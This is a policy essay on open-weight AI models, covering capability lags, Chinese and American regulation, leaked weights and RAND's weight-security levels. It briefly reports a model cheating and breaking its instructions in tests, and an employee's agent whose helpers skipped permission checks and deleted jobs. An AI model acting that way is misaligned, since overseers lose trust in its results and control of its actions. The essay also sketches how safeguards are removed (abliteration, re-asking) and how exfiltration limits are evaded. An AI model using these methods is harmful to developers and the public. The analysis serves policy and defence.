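Developers can train a model for well-known tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test that developers could not have trained on. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and by 36 on PortBench. The two tests involve different work, so training for the public test may explain only part of the difference between those gaps.

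Training a model for a particular skill doesn't always bias estimates of the lag. According to Axios, Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity. If that made the model better at real hacking, its short lag there is genuine, but it is weak evidence about the model's other abilities. Cheating is a clearer problem. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model cheated and broke its instructions in tests by Irregular. Closed models may cheat too, so cheating could make the lag look shorter or longer than it really is.

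Saturated tests, on which nearly every model gets nearly everything right, also hide a lag. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 97.1%, but trailed it by 19 points on PortBench. Statistical methods that account for each test's difficulty reduce this problem, but only if some tests are still hard enough to separate the best models.

The choice of metric can change whether open-weight or closed models lead. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) rescored a cybersecurity benchmark with different metrics. On one stage of the benchmark, the median open-weight model led the median closed model 0.63 to 0.43 under the original metric but trailed 0.63 to 0.70 under the new one.

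Safeguards can make closed models look weaker than they are. SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on Opus 4.7 because the model consistently refused. To avoid this effect, CAISI tested closed models with system-level safeguards, such as request filters, switched off. Mozilla notes that the Artificial Analysis scores for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol measure the systems as customers get them.

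Researchers should test models with safeguards off to find out when an open-weight model will catch up in ability. But a criminal gets the closed model with its safeguards on. If those safeguards block help with an attack and GLM-5.2 provides it, the open-weight model may already be more useful to the criminal, even if it is less capable.

Leaving out unreleased models can make the lag look shorter than it is. Raschka counts only public models, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This matters most in a contest between states, where a government might use a model that its developer never sells. It matters less for defenders, unless the developer gives them early access.

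Some errors in testing make open-weight models look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to get their best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated their ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Zhipu supplied. Open-weight models can be cheaper to run, too. At advertised prices, one attempt at a cyber range cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with a cheaper model, and tests that give every model the same number of attempts don't account for this.

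### Why publication cannot be undone

People keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards after its release. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many topics) in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers can still patch or withdraw the models.

The developer of an open-weight model can patch only its own hosted service. Other people can keep and share their copies of the original weights. A court could order the developer and the main download sites to remove the file, which would make it harder to find, but existing copies would still work. Releasing a safer version doesn't stop attackers from using the old one. Honest users benefit from this permanence, because no provider can change or withdraw a model they have built on.

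Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu added protections to GLM-5.3, including screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring are separate programs that a person running the weights can leave out. Only the training is part of the weights, and it is often easy to reverse. Users can do so through fine-tuning or through abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusals and edits the weights to suppress it.

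Attackers may need little effort to get help from open-weight models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of CAISI's ten exploit-development tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

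Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might be more durable, because the model would have no hidden skill for a user to recover. This would work better for rare knowledge, such as details about particular pathogens, than for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A user who has the missing material could still fine-tune the model on it or put it in a prompt. AISI thinks combining several methods could meaningfully reduce the risk, but no current approach guarantees safety.

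Developers therefore need to take most precautions before they release the weights. Zhipu planned to spend the two weeks before GLM-5.3's release testing and strengthening its safeguards. Defenders can also use the time before open-weight models catch up to find and fix flaws. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Each fix protects only the users who install it, as Epoch AI's Firefox test illustrates, so defenders also need some of that time to distribute fixes.

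## What one country can restrict when its rival publishes model weights

A government can forbid its own companies to publish a dangerous model, but people everywhere can still download a similar one if a rival country's companies publish it. Suppose the United States barred American developers from publishing any model that can build working cyberattacks. Amazon would lose customers to the Chinese developer Moonshot. American firms that wanted to run such a model on their own machines would have to use a Chinese one or do without. A criminal in a third country would still download the Chinese model.

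A milder form of this objection applies to rules for closed models. In August 2026 the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which companies submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that some experts thought this could give Chinese competitors an edge, because the framework does not cover open models and Chinese companies have little reason to cooperate with Washington.

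The argument works only if the rival's models are nearly as good at the dangerous task as the restricted models, its companies keep publishing them, and those companies' progress doesn't depend on the restricted models.

### How close and how independent the rival is

Chinese open-weight models are close to the American frontier in hacking. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 carried out a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. In another, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview.

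Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, which kept that level of capability from the public for four to five months, until Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. The restriction gave defenders time to fix their software but could not withhold the capability permanently.

In biology, the lag is too poorly measured to say whether the argument applies.

A similar model also doesn't give every user similar power. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, points out that Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities when used by a skilled team with Anthropic's computing resources. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he asks which attackers have the skill, computing power and motive for a serious attack and lack only a better model, and there may be few of them.

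A ban on publishing American model weights would barely slow Chinese developers, who already make the best open-weight models. A limit on selling the strongest closed models might slow them more, because they could no longer train their own models on those models' outputs, a technique called distillation. The size of that effect is unknown, and Chinese developers could still distil older American models or one another's.

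### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, has said the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind because it showed that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from an API. Li also explained that Americans "just don't accept your API" if the company is Chinese (quoted in Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). An American customer who runs the weights on American machines doesn't have to send any data to China.

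Downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. WYSU (2026) reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing a product on a Moonshot model.

Publishing also helps a company that has too few chips to serve its customers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Once Moonshot published the weights, other companies could serve those customers with their own hardware.

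Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because they can adapt their products to a published model. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that computing systems based on Alibaba and Huawei chips could run Kimi K3 within about a day of the release of its weights.

American chip controls seem to strengthen one motive Chinese developers have for publishing model weights, even if they also make the published models weaker. A developer with plenty of chips could more easily keep its best model closed and sell access to it.

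The Chinese state has its own reasons for supporting open models. Xi Jinping called for more open source in a speech at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. At the same conference, 29 countries founded a Chinese-led organisation that promises developing countries access to AI. Cheung and Wang cite a Chinese law professor who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. Chinese officials also want government offices, banks and the army to be able to run models offline, on classified data, without relying on a foreign supplier that could cut them off. This requires copies of the weights, but not their public release.

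Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) judged in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support had played a substantial role in the growth of Chinese open-weight models, but that it was not guaranteed to continue.

Giving a model away brings in no money directly, so developers have begun to charge the companies that host it. Kimi K3's licence requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Alibaba sought a similar revenue-sharing arrangement for Qwen 3.8. Goldman Sachs thinks other Chinese developers could follow, Dina (2026) reports in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*. If these fees bring in money, developers will have a stronger commercial reason to keep publishing weights.

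### Whether they will keep publishing

Some Chinese companies already keep models closed. ByteDance has never published the weights of its Doubao models, and earlier in 2026 Alibaba sold the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks Alibaba probably did this for commercial reasons, because it runs a large cloud business and has the capacity to serve customers itself. Alibaba resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8.

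Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a Chinese developer slowing a release over safety. The company published the weights two weeks after launching the model, to allow time for testing and stronger safeguards. It said the model's hacking skills had improved faster than expected late in training.

Zhipu's caution may have added only a few days to the delay, since Moonshot had waited 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. Zhipu then released the most capable open-weight hacking model that CAISI had tested. Zhipu's decision suggests that a Chinese developer will take precautions before publishing a dangerous model, but it is not yet evidence that one would refuse to publish.

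The Chinese government has considered going further. In early July, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to The Wire China. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law.

Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules that depend on a model's capabilities. Chen Bing of Nankai University would let companies publish basic models after filing with a regulator, require security assessments and export controls for frontier models, and generally keep closed any models that bear on national security. Huang Li wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help make biological or chemical weapons. Cheung and Wang report growing support for such a tiered system,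 and state media had begun to explain the idea to the public by late July.

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and of core technology from models trained on key sensitive national data. It would restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI.

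China's draft AI export rules cover restricted technology that a company sends abroad for others to run, but not remote use through an API or an app. This distinction makes sense for nonproliferation, because a developer who sells only remote access can still withdraw it. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says open-source exports would get simplified licensing, so some new releases might need approval, though it is unclear how hard that would be to get.

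Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day the draft appeared, and the public could comment until 15 November. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the comment period, so the proposal did not immediately stop frontier releases.

Webster expects Beijing to intervene only when it sees security risks that it cannot reduce in other ways and that outweigh the economic and diplomatic benefits of publication. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt intervention, because the government already monitors online activity closely. More plausibly, Beijing would act after someone used a Chinese model in a cyberattack on China or demonstrated that a model can help create a pathogen. Even then, officials might demand safer training data or better refusals and still allow publication.

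Chinese officials may also think they can safely wait. If American developers reach each new level of capability first, they will probably encounter its dangers first too, and Beijing could stop a Chinese release in the months that follow. That plan would fail if the danger became obvious only after Chinese companies had published a similar model.

### The American debate over a ban

US officials had considered restricting Chinese models a year before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas from 2025:

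- The Commerce Department would add several Chinese developers to the Entity List.
- The NSA and the White House cyber office would issue a warning about Chinese developers, to discourage American companies from using their models.
- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department would restrict the models through its powers over technology supply chains.

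Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, security hawks had more influence, and a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, could compete with the best American ones.

The strongest opposition came from people who thought a ban would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. American companies had few powerful American open-weight models to choose from, and the Chinese models were cheaper. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter against restrictions, argues that open weights keep customers from being locked into a single supplier. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others signed it.

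Chinese commentators also called a ban unenforceable. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) that China's progress does not depend entirely on American computing power and that American companies benefit from Chinese models.

In response, the administration defended open weights in general but accused Moonshot of distilling an American model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for industrial-scale distillation. These penalties would let the government punish particular Chinese companies without restricting everyone's open models.

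Diplomatic concerns have also held the US government back. A committee of US agencies recommended adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the White House held off before Donald Trump's visit to China, according to a Reuters report carried by TechRadar. Semafor reported that China promised to retaliate when the US threatened sanctions in the summer.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation or banned Chinese open-weight models from general commercial use. No general ban seems to have followed by early December. In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, which may make later models harder to train but does not affect weights already published.

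Congress was still considering narrower restrictions when Zhou described them. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. A section of the Senate's defence bill would ban the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, or models substantially derived from theirs.

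### Whom a ban could reach

An Entity List designation would probably do less than its supporters hope. Axios writes that it would effectively cut off American access to a developer's models without a licence. But Zhipu is already on the list, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have still integrated its models. People can download a published file without sending the listed company anything. A listing might still deter cautious customers.

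The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers would reach further. In June 2024, the department used them to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software, because Russian law could force the Russian company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025, it banned a whole category of Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars. Just Security suggests using either approach to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs.

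Such a rule would be much easier to enforce against some users than others.

| User | How the government could enforce a ban | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies and their suppliers | Purchasing rules and contracts | Products whose makers hide which model they used |
| American cloud companies and hosts | Inspections, fines and lawsuits | Customers who move to a foreign host |
| Large American companies | Audits, liability and reports from employees | Copies used quietly inside the company |
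| Individuals and small groups in America | Prosecution, if someone discovers the copy | Most private use |
| Users abroad | Pressure on other governments | Nearly everyone, unless those governments agree |

Cloud companies are the easiest private targets because they advertise what they host and have a lot to lose. Kimi K3's licence also requires large hosts to make a deal with Moonshot, which the government could forbid. Removing large hosts would inconvenience many ordinary users, because running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. It would be less of an obstacle to an attacker who is well funded or rents from a host in another country.

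Rules on derived models are harder to enforce. A company that fine-tunes Kimi K3 and renames it may leave recognisable traces in the weights, but an inspector would need access to the weights to find them. If a company instead trained a different model on Kimi K3's answers, that model's weights might contain no such traces. The Senate proposal covers both cases, so enforcing it would rely heavily on suppliers telling the truth about how they built their models.

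How useful a ban would be depends on its purpose. Much of the American debate concerns hidden backdoors, insecure code, Chinese propaganda and the loss of business to Chinese companies. A ban that applied to American hosts and government suppliers could reduce those risks, because the people it protects also have to obey it. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, argues that even data security depends on who runs the server, not who made the model. A ban would do very little to keep hacking or biological capabilities from criminals and terrorists, who can ignore the law or live where it doesn't apply.

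Just Security argues for public testing before any restriction, because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. Testing can't undo a model's release, but allies might be more willing to restrict the model if they had helped to measure its dangers.

### Open weights from outside China

If China stopped publishing its best models, people could still download others. By Raschka's count, Amazon's open-weight Ergo was about three months further behind the best public closed models in early December than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was. Losing the Chinese models would therefore have set back the best available open-weight model by about three months. The gap could grow if Chinese developers kept improving their models and nobody else published anything comparable.

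The French company Mistral published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, The Next Web reported. Reflection AI, an American start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, published its first model, Beam, the same month. An agreement limited to the United States and China would cover American companies such as Amazon and Reflection AI but not Mistral.

American policy currently favours more open-weight releases, partly to win users back from Chinese developers. The White House's August framework explicitly avoids restricting open models after release. A government that encourages its own companies to publish their best models will struggle to persuade a rival to stop, even if it wants limits only on the most dangerous models.

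### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They met again in Washington on 25 September and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News (2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). AsiaOne describes a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. Mills (2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*) describes a weaker agreement to keep talking and to discuss how to notify each other of incidents.

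Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI as it was. Neither position limits what companies may publish. According to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Trump left for Asia on 16 November expecting a third meeting with Xi that year. The trip seems to have produced no agreement on open weights.

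The two countries may still have some common ground. Huang Li proposes a list of models that nobody may publish, and Hendrycks and colleagues similarly propose an international ban on publishing models with an expert virologist's skills. Webster notes that a disaster caused by a Chinese model could damage China's reputation, much as the Covid pandemic did.

Each government could easily see whether the other's companies had published a forbidden model, but by then people would have copies. An effective agreement would therefore need tests before publication. A fixed waiting period between launching a model and publishing its weights would be a modest start. The British and American institutes published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills in the 11 days between its launch and the release of its weights, though neither had the power to stop the release.

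## Leaked and stolen model weights

A closed model's weights can get out without the developer's consent if someone with permission to use them passes them on or an intruder copies them. Both have happened, but there is no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed language model's weights.

### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

NovelAI sells AI writing and drawing tools. In October 2022 intruders broke into its systems and took source code and a model for anime-style images, which soon circulated as torrents. A torrent has no central host to shut down, because the people downloading a file pass pieces of it to one another. NovelAI was still sending takedown notices on 30 November, eight weeks after the breach. In response to one notice, the code-hosting site GitHub let the owners of some or all of the named projects make changes before it disabled anything (GitHub, 2022).

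By then, removing the original files would have achieved little. Hobbyists had fine-tuned the stolen model or merged it with others by averaging their weights, and shared the results under new names. Most anime models of that generation descended from the stolen model. Stable Diffusion XL, a stronger free base model, came out in July 2023, nine months after the breach.

Meta's language model LLaMA probably leaked through someone Meta had approved. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers, government agencies and non-governmental organisations that agreed to a noncommercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta decided on applications case by case, CyberScoop reported. A week after the offer, someone posted a torrent link on the message board 4chan. Futurism judged the most likely source to be a person with early access. LLaMA was good for its time and had beaten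 GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison.

Users quickly put copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. One asked Meta to add the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. Meta responded with takedown notices, and GitHub (2023) applied one of them to a network of 403 projects because Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed to the same extent. The takedowns made LLaMA harder to find on GitHub but did not affect the torrents. In July 2023 Meta published a better model, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The leak had given the public a model of that kind about four and a half months early.

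The third model appeared online in January 2024 under the name Miqu. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. It was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning it stored each weight less precisely to save space. It also carried a watermark, which might help a developer trace a leak but does not stop anyone from running the model.

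In users' early tests, Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model on most tasks, and on one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mistral apparently did not try to remove it, so the leak doesn't show whether takedowns work. Meta published the stronger Llama 3 less than three months later.

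In a more recent leak, in 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, but no model weights. GitHub users made more than 8,000 copies despite mass takedowns, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. Source code spreads more easily than a frontier model's weights because it is far smaller, but LLaMA's spread suggests that file size isn't much of an obstacle once enough people want the file.

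Takedowns can keep a leaked model off the main sites and out of the products of companies that fear a lawsuit, but they do little to stop criminals from using it.

### What the lack of known thefts can show

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed public study of the problem. It identifies one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing LLaMA and Miqu. No one has shown that either leak involved a break-in. The NovelAI leak did, but that model generated images.

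The absence of later cases is good evidence that nobody has published the weights of a model such as Claude Opus or GPT-6. If someone had, thousands of people would have downloaded them, and researchers could have compared the leaked model's answers with those from the developer's API. So terrorists and small criminal groups probably have not obtained a frontier model from a public leak.

The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that spies have not stolen model weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to use it secretly. The developer might not notice the theft, or might not disclose it. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of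 had never become public.

Even when a company notices a breach, the public may hear about it late. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The press did not report it until more than a year later.

Alibaba probably had no copy of the Claude models it was distilling. If it had already had the weights, it could have generated the answers it wanted on its own machines, without thousands of false accounts. A Chinese intelligence agency might still have a copy that it does not share.

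### RAND's five security levels

How well a developer protects its weights depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins, and attackers have used the vast majority of them in the real world. RAND then defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker that a system at each level could probably stop.

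| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, and software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
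| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount over 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, and weights protected even while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which mount only a handful | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for those serving customers |

The levels are cumulative. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because a state may hold many zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor) and use them to get through several layers at once. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, since a developer with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

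RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Serving customers makes SL5 harder to reach, because a model that answers requests over the internet cannot sit on a completely isolated network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first version of a standard for building data centres that might meet the level. It gives developers a specification to work towards, but it is not evidence that any of them has reached SL5.

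The experts agreed closely on what SL1 and SL2 require but much less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. A developer could therefore carry out every measure on RAND's list for SL4 or SL5 and still not know how secure its weights were.

### What the developers claim

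Anthropic has published the most specific claims. It adopted a standard it calls ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 aims to protect weights against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. It excludes three kinds of attacker:

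- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten non-state groups with resources comparable to a state's
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access

The last exclusion puts the claim somewhat below RAND's SL3, which covers disgruntled employees. Critics and an Anthropic employee have also argued online over whether cloud company staff with physical access to the machines count as sophisticated insiders.

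Anthropic lists ten notable controls. For example, a second employee must approve access to weights, and only approved software can run on staff devices. Privileged users of its cloud systems must log in again every hour, and stolen credentials do not work from an unapproved network. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next edition, found the same scope and ten controls. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them, without indicating which. Anthropic also stated that no frontier developer, including itself, could stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

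Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it claims for itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on its 2026 safety policy, notes that the recommendations name RAND's SL4 and call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Google DeepMind's safety framework has likewise recommended levels from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. These are goals for particular stages of AI development and don't show how secure a company is now.

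Outside estimates are mostly close to Anthropic's account. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. The talk *Security* places most of them between finishing SL2 and solidly meeting SL3. It adds that the most advanced may have some SL4 measures and that a few companies have much weaker security. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that frontier companies are at least several years from even a minimal version of SL5.

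Earlier judgements were harsher. The Washington Times (2024) reported that an investigation by Gladstone AI, coordinated with the US State Department, found minimal security measures at AI companies and people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. Security has probably improved since then, but the recent estimates are informed opinions, and none is based on a published attempt to steal a frontier model. It seems fairly safe to conclude that leading developers could stop most criminals but not reliably stop a determined major power.

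The August report, as the blogger summarises it, also gives reasons why weights may become harder to protect. Developers keep adding computing sites at companies whose security varies, and attackers' tools improve as AI does. Rivals also have more to gain from stealing weights if defences against distillation work and identity checks keep banned customers out.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

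Frontier weights are much bigger than most of the secrets that spies steal. A developer can exploit this by limiting how much data leaves the systems that hold them. The time needed to copy a model out is:

time = number of weights × bytes per weight / data rate

A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up about 1 terabyte. An intruder could copy it out in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second. At 1 megabyte a second, the transfer would take about 12 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice an unusual flow of data and cut it off.

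The limit could be tighter still on machines that only answer customers. A server that generates 10,000 tokens a second across all its users, at about four bytes per token, needs to send only about 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 290 days, and an open-weight model would probably have caught up by then. Machines used for training and research are harder to restrict, because engineers regularly move weights and large datasets between them.

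Thieves have ways around such limits. They could quantise the weights to half a byte each, which would halve the time with some loss of quality. If the limit applied separately to each machine, they could send different parts of the file through ten machines at once and cut 12 days to about 28 hours, so the limit has to cover their combined traffic. Someone inside the building could copy the file to a portable drive and avoid the network. An intruder who controlled the software that enforces the limit could switch the limit off, which is why RAND's SL4 calls for limits built into hardware.

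Anthropic's version works at the network level, and the company claims only that it makes theft slower and easier to detect. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the method. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with nearly all legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Its effectiveness depends heavily on monitoring. Twelve days is a long time to go unnoticed if someone is checking the traffic, but a state intruder who can stay hidden for years can copy slowly.

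### Insiders, outsiders and suppliers

Two cases from October 2026 illustrate the threats from employees and from outside hackers, although no one reported the loss of weights in either case. On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. A hidden recorder might pick up plans and trade secrets, but it cannot copy a terabyte of model weights.

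In the other case, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), the researchers said the intrusion took under 12 hours and gave them access to salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

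There is no public evidence that the engineer or Cathedral tried to reach the weights, so neither case shows how well they were protected. The intrusion does show that outsiders could quickly get into a leading developer's office systems. A more hostile intruder could then use internal messages to work out which employees can approve access to weights, and whom to deceive or bribe.

Unlike an outside hacker, an insider starts out knowing where the weights are, may already have permission to use them, and can make suspicious activity look like ordinary work. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk but disagreed about the remedy. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a drastic limit was unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers run and study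 a model without copying it would make the choice easier.

Insiders and outsiders can also be hard to tell apart, since a hacker who steals an employee's login looks like that employee. Requiring a second person's approval helps against both.

Developers also have to watch what employees' AI agents do. According to the blogger's account of Anthropic's August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agent's helpers. Anthropic discovered the problem only because one helper deleted many other jobs, apparently by mistake. An agent that quietly copied files might have taken longer to find, though other controls could have stopped the files from leaving. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the helpers from skipping permission checks.

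Judging by the known leaks, suppliers and customers are another weak spot. A customer's employee leaked Miqu, and an approved recipient probably leaked LLaMA. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. For roughly two weeks, the key gave access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected defenders. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

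The contractors could use Mythos Preview but never had its weights, so Anthropic could end their access completely. If Anthropic had given its partners copies of the weights, as Mistral did with its early-access customer, it could not have taken back a leaked copy.

### What a thief gets

A thief can use a stolen model as freely as an open-weight one and avoids the cost of training, which RAND puts at nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief must know the model's architecture to run it, but might be able to infer that from the structure of the weights.

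Running a stolen model also takes computing power, which could seriously constrain anyone who wants to run many copies. The thief does not get the methods and data needed to train the next version, or the developer's later improvements, so the copy falls behind as soon as a better model comes out. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness* that the theft of GPT-4's weights would matter little. He worried about the weights of much more capable future models, and about the research secrets behind them, which companies were already developing under weak security.

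Instead of stealing a model, an attacker can wait for an equally good open-weight one, which has recently taken about three to seven months. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, which had similar hacking skills to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, on 14 August 2026 and published its weights about two weeks later. If a thief had copied Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it in April and needed a month to get it running, they could have used it roughly three months before GLM-5.3 launched and three and a half months before its weights were free to download. The lead would have been shorter if copying the file had taken longer.

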